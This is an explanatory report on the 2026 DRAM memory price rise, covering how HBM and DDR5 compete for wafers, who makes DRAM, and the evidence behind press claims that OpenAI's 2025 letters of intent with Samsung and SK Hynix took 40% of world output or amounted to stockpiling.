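# How press coverage linked Sam Altman's RAM remark to the 2026 memory price rise and OpenAI's memory buying

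## Why data centers and home computers compete for the same memory chips

Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" for scarce memory chips to sit mostly idle in home computers in an episode of the interview podcast Cheeky Pint released on 29 October 2026. News outlets soon linked the remark to a steep rise in memory prices and to OpenAI's own memory buying.

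The chips are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which most of the coverage called RAM. Moon (2026), in *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM in your own computer*, quoted Altman's phrase "the world's limited supply of DRAM", which suggests that homes and data centers draw on a single supply. That is much closer to the truth for the factories, where the same few companies turn the same silicon wafers into one kind of memory or another. It is mostly wrong for finished products, since the memory in an AI server will seldom fit a desktop PC, or the other way round.

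### What DRAM does and who buys it

Long-term storage is too slow for a processor to work from directly, so the computer first copies programs and data into DRAM. Each DRAM cell holds one bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to renew it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. Buyers look at capacity, in gigabytes, which limits how much the machine can hold in memory, and bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, which limits how fast the processor can access it.

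PCs and ordinary servers use DDR5, the current standard type of memory. Desktop PCs take it on plug-in modules. Servers use a different module, the RDIMM, which has an extra chip to relay signals so that one machine can hold far more memory. Phones and thin laptops use a low-power type called LPDDR. AI processors need more bandwidth than any of these offer, so memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) that sits beside the processor. Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, puts the bandwidth of one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors, at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes per second. A DDR5 module provides 50 to 100 gigabytes per second.

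Data centers buy DDR5 and low-power DRAM as well as HBM. According to Futurum Group's *Can Micron’s Modular Memory Upgrade Help NVIDIA’s CPUs Outperform?*, HBM supplies the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computing, low-power DRAM serves the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that work alongside them, and DDR5 modules go into conventional servers.

Data centers are using more ordinary processors (CPUs) because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, need them to run tools and manage the work. The ratio of GPUs to CPUs in cloud AI systems is narrowing from 4:1 to 2:1 and heading towards 1:1, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, each CPU socket comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation and about as much as 47 desktop PCs with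 32 gigabytes each. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* concludes that PC and smartphone makers now compete directly with the big cloud companies for the same factory capacity.

### How a wafer becomes one product or another

A memory factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers over several months, then cuts each wafer into hundreds of dies. The industry therefore measures capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production. How many gigabytes those wafers yield depends on what the maker chooses to build.

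A gigabyte of HBM takes up far more wafer than a gigabyte of DDR5. In the American memory maker Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra put this "trade ratio" at 3 to 1 and said it rises with each generation of HBM. According to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026), Micron executive Sumit Sadana repeated the figure in August 2026, saying that making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of DDR. He expected the ratio to reach nearly 4 to 1 with HBM4E, which Micron plans to ramp up in 2027. The ratio for HBM4, the generation now going into Vera Rubin, is presumably between the two.

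HBM needs more silicon per bit partly because the layers of a stack pass power and signals through vertical connections in the silicon, which take up room that could otherwise hold memory cells. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, found that DDR4 (the standard before DDR5) from the Korean maker SK Hynix holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 holds 0.16, so the HBM3 needs about 1.85 times the area for the same number of bits. This is an older pair of chips from one maker, but it suggests that die area alone accounts for less than the full factor of three. Much of the remainder probably comes from waste, since one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer in a stack of twelve had a 98% chance of coming through assembly intact, only about 78% of the stacks would work.

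Suppose a fab processes 90,000 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and its owner moves 30,000 of them to HBM. DDR5 output falls by a third. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit, those 30,000 wafers yield only as many bits as 10,000 DDR5 wafers. The fab's total output in bits therefore drops by 22%, even though it processes the same number of wafers.

Makers accepted that trade because HBM was more profitable. Naji says HBM sells at roughly three to four times the price of ordinary memory and brings in more revenue and profit per wafer. But a maker needs about three times the price per bit to earn the same revenue from a wafer, and HBM's price is no longer above that level. TechRadar cites a Counterpoint estimate from late October 2026 that DRAM had reached about $2 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte), while HBM4 was heading toward $4. At those prices, a wafer of DDR5 brings in more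 than a wafer of HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had forecast a year earlier that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. Makers now have good reason to produce ordinary DRAM, but home PC owners gain little from this while server operators are bidding for the same chips.

### Who makes DRAM

Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate the business together with Micron. The research firm TrendForce tracks their shares of worldwide DRAM revenue. The table combines TrendForce's numbers from two 2026 Evertiq articles, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*. Only the third-quarter share of the Chinese maker CXMT comes from elsewhere, and it is Counterpoint's estimate.

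| Maker | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38.5% | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | 28.8% | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| Micron | 22.4% | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| CXMT | 7.6% | 9.5% | about 9% |

The big three together took 87% of revenue in the third quarter. Counterpoint's figures for them, 38%, 29% and 21%, are almost identical. All of these percentages are shares of revenue, not of production capacity. A maker that sells a lot of expensive server memory will have a larger share of revenue than of wafers.

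CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is the only Chinese company of comparable size. 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, reports that its DRAM market share rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later, though it fell by a point between the second and third quarters of 2026. GamesBeat, also drawing on Counterpoint, attributes the growth to Chinese demand for conventional DRAM and to new capacity.

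There is little sign so far that CXMT, a newcomer that makes mostly ordinary memory, is bringing relief to PC buyers. Its gross margin for the third quarter was 89.53%, which suggests that it is not undercutting its rivals. Its output is also moving toward data centers. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*, CXMT now earns more from servers than from mobile devices, for the first time. Counterpoint expects CXMT's market share to come under further pressure as competitors ship more of the more expensive HBM4.

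Some much smaller makers, including Nanya and Winbond in Taiwan, depend largely on older types of DRAM that the big three are moving away from. Nanya's revenue rose by 59.9% in a single quarter, to nearly $4.18 billion, but that is only about 2% of the market.

### Contract prices and spot prices

Large buyers, such as PC manufacturers and cloud companies, negotiate a contract price with the memory makers, usually for a quarter at a time. The talks can run well into that quarter. On 29 October 2025, four weeks into the fourth quarter, TrendForce noted that buyers and suppliers had still not settled that quarter's final contract prices. The spot price is the day-to-day price of chips sold outside these contracts, mostly to traders and smaller firms. It reacts faster, so a headline about spot prices may describe a jump that has not yet reached most of the industry's customers. Shop prices also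 include the module maker's and the retailer's costs, and they follow chip prices with some delay.

Any claim about how much "memory prices" have risen depends on this distinction. TechRadar reported that the contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose more than fivefold between October 2025 and September 2026.

Contracts have also become longer. By December 2025, Micron had agreed price and volume for its entire 2026 output of HBM. Evertiq's December report describes North American cloud companies signing multi-year supply agreements and then ordering additional server modules. Price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy. When memory is short, further price increases fall on the rest, and customers without an agreement also have less uncommitted output to bid for.

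### Why supply responds so slowly

High memory prices lead to more production, but only years later. Chip factories, or fabs, need cleanrooms, where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits, and Micron warned in December 2025 that these were taking longer to build in every region. Micron had moved up the schedule for its first new fab in Idaho and expected the first wafers there in mid-2027. A second Idaho fab was to start operating by the end of 2028, and a New York site, where Micron planned to break ground in early 2026, would add supply only from 2030. In November 2026, Counterpoint expected that most of the important new fabs across the industry would not produce until 2028.

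Until then, makers can increase output from their existing factories, mainly by moving to finer manufacturing processes that fit more bits on each wafer. Micron expected such gains to lift the industry's shipments by around 20% in 2026. It also said it could not meet demand from customers in any market segment.

The same delay has long caused booms and busts in the industry. When prices are high, every maker orders new capacity at about the same time, so the new fabs open together, sometimes after demand has cooled. Because most of a fab's cost is already sunk, its owner keeps it running and sells the chips at whatever price they fetch. Prices collapse, investment stops, and the next shortage begins. Fortune (2026) says memory has historically been "the most brutally cyclical corner of the semiconductor industry", and Cutress (2026), in *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory*, describes decades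 of overcapacity and correction.

The last big memory boom before this one peaked in 2018, when server memory cost about $1 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint. Before the current rise, DRAM was selling for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. The two figures don't cover exactly the same products, but prices clearly fell by well over half. Micron set a record for quarterly free cash flow in 2018 that stood for seven years.

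Companies with that experience have reason to be careful about building for demand that may not last. When Mehrotra said he regretted leaving customers short, he also promised to stay "disciplined" with capital spending. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* suggests that long-term agreements may make the cycle milder this time, because large buyers will depend less on the spot market. That is plausible, but the agreements have not yet been through a downturn, when customers committed to high prices would have a strong reason to renegotiate.

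### Running AI at home

One use of home memory, local inference, is especially relevant to the dispute. Inference means running a trained AI model to get answers from it, and local inference means doing so on one's own computer instead of in a data center. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*, Altman was discussing the idea that people will run freely available models on PCs they already own or plan to build, about 29 minutes into the episode.

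It takes a lot of memory because a language model consists of billions of learned numbers, its parameters, and the computer needs them at hand for every piece of text it produces. The minimum is easy to work out:

memory for the model = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at the common precision of two bytes each, fills 60 gigabytes, too much for a desktop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Users get around this by rounding the parameters to fewer digits, a technique called quantization. At half a byte per parameter, the same model needs 15 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. That leaves room for the operating system and for the data the model stores about the conversation, which grows as the conversation does. Many people load such models into a graphics card's memory instead, but that is also DRAM.

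Fitting the model is only half the problem. To produce each new fragment of a word, a simple model of this kind has to read through all 15 gigabytes. At Naji's figures, one DDR5 module could supply the data for roughly three to seven fragments a second, and a pair working in parallel for about twice that. A single HBM3E stack could manage 80 or more. (Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters at each step and so run faster, but all the parameters still take up memory.)

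A data center can also share one copy of a model among many users, because its processor can fetch a parameter once and apply it to dozens of people's requests in the same pass. A copy on a home computer serves one household and sits idle between questions. But a PC owner who closes the model can use the 15 gigabytes for a game or a browser, and even someone who never runs a model needs DRAM to start the computer.

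## October 2025 onward: OpenAI's memory agreements, the 40% figure and the stockpiling accusation

Sam Altman met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, and the chairmen of Samsung and SK Group, which includes SK Hynix, in Seoul on 1 October 2025. That day, both groups signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, the programme in which OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank plan to build very large AI data centers. A letter of intent describes planned business but usually doesn't oblige either side to buy or sell anything. Much of the later argument about OpenAI's memory comes from people treating these letters as purchases.

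### What the three companies announced

OpenAI, SK Group and Samsung all published the number 900,000, but they described it somewhat differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix intended to raise their output of advanced memory and were "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". SK Group (2025) presented the number as the upper end of OpenAI's demand for HBM and promised a production system that could meet it. Samsung (2025) presented it as OpenAI's projected demand for memory in general and promised only to "contribute toward meeting this need".

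The 900,000 wafers a month in OpenAI's sentence must be OpenAI's own demand, as Samsung and SK Hynix described it. The sentence alone could also mean the two makers' production target for all their customers, but they already made more than that. DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift* cites estimates from the news site ZDNet Korea that put Samsung's DRAM capacity at 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix's at about 500,000. Meeting OpenAI's demand from the factories they had in 2025 would have taken about four-fifths of their combined DRAM output.

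Altman was less definite. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Surges Over 8%* quotes him as saying that Stargate's overall demand "could reach up to 900,000 units per month" and that he hoped to get a significant portion of it from Samsung and SK. So 900,000 wafers a month was the most OpenAI might want from all its suppliers, and the two Korean companies would provide an unstated part of that.

The 2029 date came from Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, who said that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers that year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). Taken literally, that could mean 900,000 for the whole year, which is only 75,000 a month. But both suppliers gave a monthly number, and *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI*, from the Korean business newspaper 매일경제, gives the target as up to 900,000 wafers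 a month by 2029, so the monthly reading is almost certainly correct.

The announcements gave no price or delivery schedule. SK Group said the companies would settle "specific supply volumes and arrangements" in further talks, and OpenAI promised more details as plans progressed. SK Group also said that 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the capacity of the entire HBM industry. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025) cited a Korean press report that SK Hynix could process about 160,000 HBM wafers a month at the time. SK Hynix had, in effect, promised to prepare for demand more than five times its own HBM production. One industry source told ZDNet Korea that the figure made sense only as OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years, which is even later than Kim's date.

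Everyone at the signing had a reason to favor a large figure. OpenAI could show investors and partners how much it expected to grow, and the government could present Korea as indispensable to the world's largest AI building project. The memory makers benefited immediately. Lee reported for Bloomberg, in *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips*, that SK Hynix's shares jumped 12%, to their highest in more than two decades, and Samsung's rose by as much as 4.7%. Because the letters set no volumes, neither maker had to turn away another customer to get this publicity.

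### How 900,000 wafers became 40%

None of the three companies mentioned 40%. The figure seems to have started with the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*, which TrendForce cited on 2 October 2025. DIGITIMES also attributes the figure to Tom's Hardware.

Tom's Hardware worked it out from estimates of factory capacity by the research firm TechInsights. DRAM makers could start 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected that to grow by 8.7% in 2025, to about 2.25 million. The rest is one division:

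900,000 ÷ 2,250,000 = 0.40

The 40% figure is calculated correctly, but it divides a 2029 target by 2025 capacity. The capacity estimate is also less certain than the round figure suggests. 매일경제 put world production at about 1.5 million wafers a month, which would make OpenAI's share 60%.

Market share gives a rough way to check which of the two is closer. Samsung and SK Hynix together had a capacity of about 1.1 million wafers or slightly more, and Reuters put their share of the DRAM market at about 70%. If they also had 70% of the wafers, the world total would be around 1.6 million and OpenAI's share would be about 56%. The 56% figure is probably too high, since both companies sell a lot of expensive memory and so have a larger share of revenue than of wafers. But a total of 2.25 million would mean that all the other makers combined had as much capacity as Samsung and SK Hynix, which looks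 too high. OpenAI's true share in 2025 was probably between 40% and 56%.

Wccftech's *AI Sparks a DRAM Supercycle After Years of Stagnation* forecasts 1.955 million wafers a month for 2026, and 900,000 is 46% of that. This forecast is lower than the Tom's Hardware number for 2025. Factories hadn't closed in the meantime, so the forecasters presumably counted differently, perhaps by leaving out some of the smaller makers or older production lines. Extending the Tom's Hardware number by another year of 8.7% growth gives 2.45 million and lowers the share to 37%.

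| World DRAM capacity | Wafers a month | 900,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Tom's Hardware | 2.25 million | 40% |
| 2025, 매일경제 | about 1.5 million | 60% |
| 2026, forecast in Wccftech | 1.955 million | 46% |
| 2026, Tom's Hardware estimate plus 8.7% | 2.45 million | 37% |
| 2029, Wccftech forecast plus 8.7% a year | 2.51 million | 36% |
| 2029, Tom's Hardware estimate plus 8.7% a year | 3.14 million | 29% |

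The two rows for 2029 compare the target with capacity in the year it was meant for. They are only illustrations, because nobody knows how fast capacity will grow once the new fabs open. Still, 29% to 36% describes what OpenAI intended better than 40% does, and it would be an extraordinary share for one customer.

### What the percentage leaves out

The 40% figure measures wafers, and OpenAI's share of the gigabytes could be much smaller. HBM needs about three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM. If OpenAI took all 900,000 wafers as HBM and the other 1.35 million in the Tom's Hardware estimate became ordinary DRAM, OpenAI's wafers would hold only as much memory as 300,000 ordinary ones. That is 300,000 out of 1.65 million, or about 18% of the gigabytes. Other buyers would still have lost the use of 40% of the wafers and the factory space needed to process them.

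It is unclear how much of the order would be HBM. SK Group mentioned only HBM. Samsung offered its whole range of DRAM, and Korean reports collected by TrendForce also listed graphics memory, low-power DRAM and storage drives.

Some of OpenAI's wafers would probably have come from new capacity and some from other customers, in proportions that no one has published, although the percentage makes it look as if they would all come out of a fixed supply. OpenAI had written of an "accelerated capacity rollout", meaning that the makers would build more. SK Hynix was due to complete a new fab in Cheongju at the end of 2025 and the first phase of another in Yongin in May 2027. Those two fabs could hardly have met such a large demand, and industry sources told the Korean press in October 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix might have to move existing lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which would leave less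 for everyone else.

Adding OpenAI's 40% to the demand from Nvidia also risks counting some of the memory twice, because most HBM reaches AI companies inside a processor. SK Hynix, for example, sells the stacks to Nvidia, which mounts them beside its GPUs and sells the result to OpenAI or one of its cloud partners. SK Group said that its partnership would support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy", which suggests that at least some of the 900,000 wafers would have reached OpenAI this way. If so, the total included wafers that Nvidia was going to order anyway. According to DIGITIMES, the Korean outlet Ddaily instead expected memory makers to supply OpenAI directly, for the AI chips OpenAI was developing with the American chip designer Broadcom. Both could be true of different parts of the order.

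These qualifications tended to disappear as others repeated the figure. Kim had said that OpenAI was "seeking to order" the wafers. By 2026, *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described OpenAI as "reportedly" securing agreements for them. Live in the Future's *OpenAI Wants 900,000 Memory Wafers a Month* called the wafers "contracted", although neither supplier had announced a contract.

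### What became of the letters

Thirteen months after the signing, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2 November 2026) still described the agreements as preliminary and the 900,000 wafers as "a production target, not a binding order". OpenAI, Samsung and SK Hynix don't appear to have announced a binding memory contract with one another or reported any deliveries under the agreements. They may have signed contracts privately, as memory makers and their customers often do.

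Other customers were more public about their memory deals. At a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, the South Korean government presented memory deals worth $950 billion over five years. 송 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*, reported that $200 billion of this was between Samsung and Broadcom, covering memory and AI chip manufacturing. The other $750 billion was between SK and a group of technology companies, of which only Nvidia was named. Kim, the adviser who had dated OpenAI's target to 2029, called the deals a kind of long-term purchase contract and said Korean companies had won firm advance orders.

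Altman attended the summit and appeared in the official photograph, but the government didn't name OpenAI as a buyer of memory. OpenAI could be one of SK's unnamed customers. It could also receive some of Broadcom's memory, since Broadcom is helping to develop OpenAI's processors.

Kim's description of the deals as firm may also be too strong. In its own announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said that it and SK Group had signed letters of intent for a plan worth more than $500 billion, which covers data centers as well as memory. Letters of intent are evidently a normal way to announce business on this scale, so signing one in 2025 doesn't suggest that OpenAI wasn't serious, though it doesn't show that OpenAI bought anything either.

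Altman returned to Korea on 30 October 2026, shortly after the release of the podcast in which he made his remark about home computers. *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that it was his first visit to Seoul in a year, after a postponed trip in June, and that he brought OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho. He met about 50 Samsung executives at what Samsung described as a seminar on AI and management, and had lunch with SK's chairman and executives from SK Hynix. SK didn't disclose what they discussed. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* notes that neither company announced a new memory deal.

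By then, Samsung had said that its HBM for 2027 was sold out, and SK Hynix had said that its production through 2029 was effectively accounted for, counting both firm contracts and volumes still under negotiation. SK Hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, told analysts that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. OpenAI may well account for some of this demand. But a company that already had a firm claim on 40% of the world's DRAM would have had less reason to send its chief executive and head of hardware to Seoul during a shortage. The visit fits better with OpenAI still needing to secure its supply, although Altman may also have come to discuss delivery timing or simply to sell OpenAI's software to Samsung.

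There is little evidence that OpenAI wants less memory than it did. Stargate was already running late when the companies signed the letters. Reuters' *Stargate Deepens Samsung-OpenAI Partnership* (2025) reports that SoftBank's finance chief said in August 2025 that negotiations and site selection were taking longer than expected. Such delays postpone the need for memory. But in September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because its data centers could not meet demand for its Astra model. This doesn't show whether Stargate is back on schedule, but it makes it unlikely that OpenAI has cut its plans for lack of customers.

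Money is a more serious obstacle. In October 2025, analysts told Reuters that 900,000 wafers of advanced DRAM would be worth more than 100 trillion won, or $70 billion. If that were the price of one month's supply, each wafer would cost about $78,000, far above prices at the time. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres and holds about 21,000 gigabits at the density that SemiAnalysis measured for SK Hynix's DDR4. Before the price rise, a gigabit cost 20 to 30 cents, so a wafer would have cost $4,200 to $6,300, and 900,000 wafers a month would have cost $45 billion to $68 billion a year. The analysts' $70 billion was therefore probably the price of a year's supply.

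At about $2 per gigabit, Counterpoint's estimate for late October 2026, the same wafers would cost about $450 billion a year, nearly as much as the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners originally planned to spend on all of Stargate. The calculation is crude, because newer chips hold more bits per wafer, HBM has its own prices, and a customer this large would negotiate a discount. But even at half that cost, OpenAI could hardly pay for the wafers from the budget Stargate had when the companies chose the target. Unless prices fall by 2029, OpenAI will have to settle for far fewer wafers.

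### The stockpiling accusation

The claim that OpenAI was storing memory it didn't need goes back at least to late November 2025. It appears in *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal*, an essay by Tom, who runs the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead. The channel covers PC hardware, relies heavily on unnamed industry sources, and shouldn't be confused with the news site Tom's Hardware. The essay is undated, but it mentions the praise Google's Gemini 3 had received "in just the past week", and the first reader comment is from 1 December.

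A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit that Tom had bought at the start of the month now cost 156% more. He blamed the size and suddenness of OpenAI's deals, panic buying by other companies, and unusually low memory stocks across the industry. He wrote of OpenAI's wafers, "Right now it seems like these wafers will just be stockpiled in warehouses."

This is a guess about the future, and Tom worded it as one. He named no warehouse and cited no source. He reasoned that OpenAI had bought raw wafers without a plan for finishing them, so it would have to store them somewhere. But one paragraph later, he wrote about how unready OpenAI was to use "their warehouses of DRAM wafers", as if the warehouses existed.

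The warehouses could hardly have existed when Tom wrote, at least not because of the letters, which the companies had signed only about eight weeks earlier. A wafer takes several months to pass through a fab, so even if SK Hynix had started wafers for OpenAI the day after signing, few if any would have been finished. For the warehouses to be real, OpenAI would have had to buy memory already in production, under some other agreement that nobody has reported.

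The channel Moore's Law Is Dead later claimed that people had seen OpenAI employees in shops trying to buy as many DDR5 kits as they could, according to Notebookcheck's *Not even gamer DDR5 RAM kits are safe from OpenAI*. It's possible that some did, since developers need PCs and a company may send someone to a shop when its usual supplier runs out. But desktop modules won't fit most AI servers, and a single CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack comes with as much DRAM as dozens of such kits. Buying up shop stock would therefore be close to useless for supplying a data center or keeping memory from Google.

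In the spring of 2026, some of OpenAI's critics began to make nearly the opposite accusation. Kotaku quoted the YouTube channel Hardware Canucks, which had said that Altman's supposed purchase of 40% of DRAM wafers "was actually him writing Letters of Intent" that he supposedly never meant to turn into orders. The channel was right about the letters, but its claim that he never meant to place the orders is another guess about intentions. This accusation is hard to reconcile with the stockpiling one, because OpenAI can't store wafers from orders it never placed.

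### Was OpenAI buying unfinished wafers?

The stockpiling theory rests mostly on the idea that OpenAI had ordered wafers instead of usable memory. That idea didn't start with Tom, as Tom's Hardware had already written in its October article, citing Bloomberg, that Samsung and SK Hynix would supply Stargate with "undiced wafers" (wafers not yet cut into chips). The article added that nobody yet knew which company would cut them.

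Lee's Bloomberg report after the signing does not include this detail. Lee wrote that the two companies would supply chips and that OpenAI could need as many as 900,000 wafers a month. Bloomberg may have published the detail in another story. Someone may also have mistaken a unit of measurement for a product, because memory makers measure capacity in wafers, much as oil companies measure output in barrels even when the oil is not put in barrels.

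The suppliers' descriptions suggest that they would deliver finished products, and neither company mentioned uncut wafers. SK Hynix signed a letter to supply HBM, and a wafer becomes HBM only after someone has cut it, stacked the dies and tested the stack. Memory makers do this difficult work themselves. Samsung advertised its skill in chip packaging as one of the advantages it could offer OpenAI.

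Tom's version went further than the one in Tom's Hardware. He said the wafers were unfinished and "not even allocated to a specific DRAM standard yet", so OpenAI could decide later whether to turn them into ordinary memory or HBM. DRAM manufacturing doesn't allow that, because the fab prints the circuits of a particular chip onto the wafer. A DDR5 die has a different layout from an HBM die, so the maker has to choose between them long before the wafer is ready for cutting. A customer can reserve capacity without deciding what to make with it, but at that point there are no wafers to store.

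Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* repeated that the deals were for raw wafers but predicted that Samsung and SK Hynix would turn them into memory. If so, the two companies would keep the wafers until the memory was finished, and OpenAI would receive the same products as any other customer.

Chip companies sometimes keep finished wafers uncut, in a reserve called a die bank, and package the chips when orders arrive. OpenAI could in principle pay a supplier to do this. The only evidence that it has done so is one sentence in one article, which cites a report that does not appear in later coverage. The claim also conflicts with what both suppliers said they would deliver.

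### Did it mean to keep memory from its rivals?

Tom's most serious charge was that "a primary goal of these deals was to deprive the market". He argued that OpenAI feared losing its lead to Google, Anthropic and others. As evidence, he cited the size of the deals, OpenAI's supposed inability to use the wafers, and its secrecy. According to his sources, neither Samsung nor SK Hynix knew how much the other was about to promise, and they might have asked for different terms if they had known.

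The claim about secrecy may be true of the negotiations, since buyers don't usually tell one supplier what they are offering another, and the announcement surprised much of the industry. But the makers must have known about each other by the time of the signing. Their chairmen had met Altman and the president together that day, and Samsung's promise to "contribute" to a demand of 900,000 wafers makes sense only if Samsung expected others to contribute too. Neither company had committed a fixed amount of its production. SK Group's statement left the volumes to later talks, in which SK Hynix could ask for any terms it wanted.

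Announcing the deal at the presidential office also makes a secret raid on the market less likely, because it gave every competitor the number and several years' notice. OpenAI could have wanted to frighten competitors, but a scare would more likely have pushed them to sign their own contracts, as Tom describes them doing. That would have raised prices for OpenAI, which had not yet secured its memory.

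OpenAI's rivals have still been able to get memory. Nvidia, which sells processors to most of OpenAI's competitors, is the leading name in SK's $750 billion of memory deals. Anthropic took part in the same summit in July 2026 and agreed to work with SK Telecom on a very large data center in Korea. SK Hynix's customers plainly don't get as much memory as they want, but these agreements make it hard to believe that OpenAI had locked its competitors out.

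OpenAI's plans explain the letters well enough without a plot. A company that intends to help build $500 billion worth of data centers needs an enormous amount of memory and would try to arrange it years ahead. During a shortage, whatever memory OpenAI gets is unavailable to others, whether or not Altman meant to hurt rivals such as Google, so their loss doesn't by itself show his intent. Tom also observed that cutting off a competitor's supplies is an old business tactic, but that shows only that OpenAI could have had such a motive.

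### Reserved, bought, installed or stored

People who say that OpenAI has "bought up" the world's memory may mean that it has reserved future production, paid for chips, put them into servers, or stored them. The evidence for each is very different.

A customer reserves memory when a maker promises it a share of future output. The October 2025 letters are a weak reservation, because either side could apparently withdraw. A contract requiring OpenAI to pay for a minimum quantity, whether or not it took delivery, would be much stronger. SK Hynix has contracts for part of its production through 2029 but hasn't said how much of that production, if any, is for OpenAI.

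OpenAI pays for a great deal of memory indirectly. When it rents computing from a cloud company, the rent covers the DRAM in the servers, even though the cloud company owns them. Likewise, the price of a GPU includes its HBM. OpenAI therefore contributes to the demand for memory, whatever happened to the letters, but that doesn't mean it owns a stockpile of chips.

Memory installed in a data center is in use, or at least available for use. OpenAI turned away new subscribers in September 2026, which suggests that it had little computing capacity to spare. Servers can still have unused memory at any moment, just as home computers do, and OpenAI has not published figures that would allow readers to compare the two.

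The best argument that OpenAI might have stockpiled memory is financial. DDR5 contract prices had risen more than fivefold by September 2026, so anyone who had stored a large amount in October 2025 would have made a large profit. A company that expected a shortage would also want some reserve in case deliveries were late.

OpenAI had a better use for memory than holding it until the price rose, since it was losing sales for lack of computing capacity. HBM is also a poor investment to hold, because makers keep releasing new versions and a stack made for one generation of processor generally won't work with the next. Some memory may still be going unused by accident, if the chips arrive on time but the building, the power supply or the processors are late. Stargate's delays make that quite plausible, and from the outside it would look much like hoarding.

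The companies could settle most of this with ordinary business records. The supply contracts would show whether OpenAI had to take a fixed quantity, and in what form. Invoices and shipping documents from Samsung and SK Hynix would show what they delivered, and to whom. OpenAI's accounts should list any memory it owns as inventory, along with deposits to suppliers and binding commitments to buy. Records from the data centers would supply the last number in a simple sum:

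memory in store = memory delivered − memory installed

The count would have to include chips that Oracle, Broadcom or a server manufacturer holds for OpenAI, or the company could appear to have no stock while its partners had plenty. A few weeks' supply would be normal, because building servers takes time and a sensible operator keeps spare parts. Several months' supply that kept growing while finished data centers were ready to use it would be good evidence of stockpiling.

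Even then, the charge about rivals would need more evidence, because a full warehouse could result from greed, caution or bad planning. The most useful documents would be the forecasts OpenAI used to decide how much to order. If it asked for about as much memory as its planned data centers could hold, the simplest explanation is that it wanted to fill them, but Tom's suspicion would be worth reconsidering if it knowingly asked for far more.

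## Late 2025 to October 2026: how far memory prices rose and why

Buyers with supply contracts paid roughly five times as much for ordinary DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year before, and prices were still rising in November. The steepest part of the rise began in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI signed its letters with Samsung and SK Hynix on the first day of that quarter, which helps explain why so many people blame the company.

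### The price record

The most widely quoted figures come from TrendForce and its price-tracking site, DRAMeXchange. They give the quarter-to-quarter change in contract prices for "conventional" DRAM (all DRAM except HBM). The table multiplies those changes together, starting from the third quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Rise on the quarter before | Price, if Q3 2025 = 100 | Industry DRAM revenue |
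|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | (base) | 100 | about $41 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 145–150 | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | 280–297 | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | 442–484 | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) | 500–571 | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | 550–657 | |

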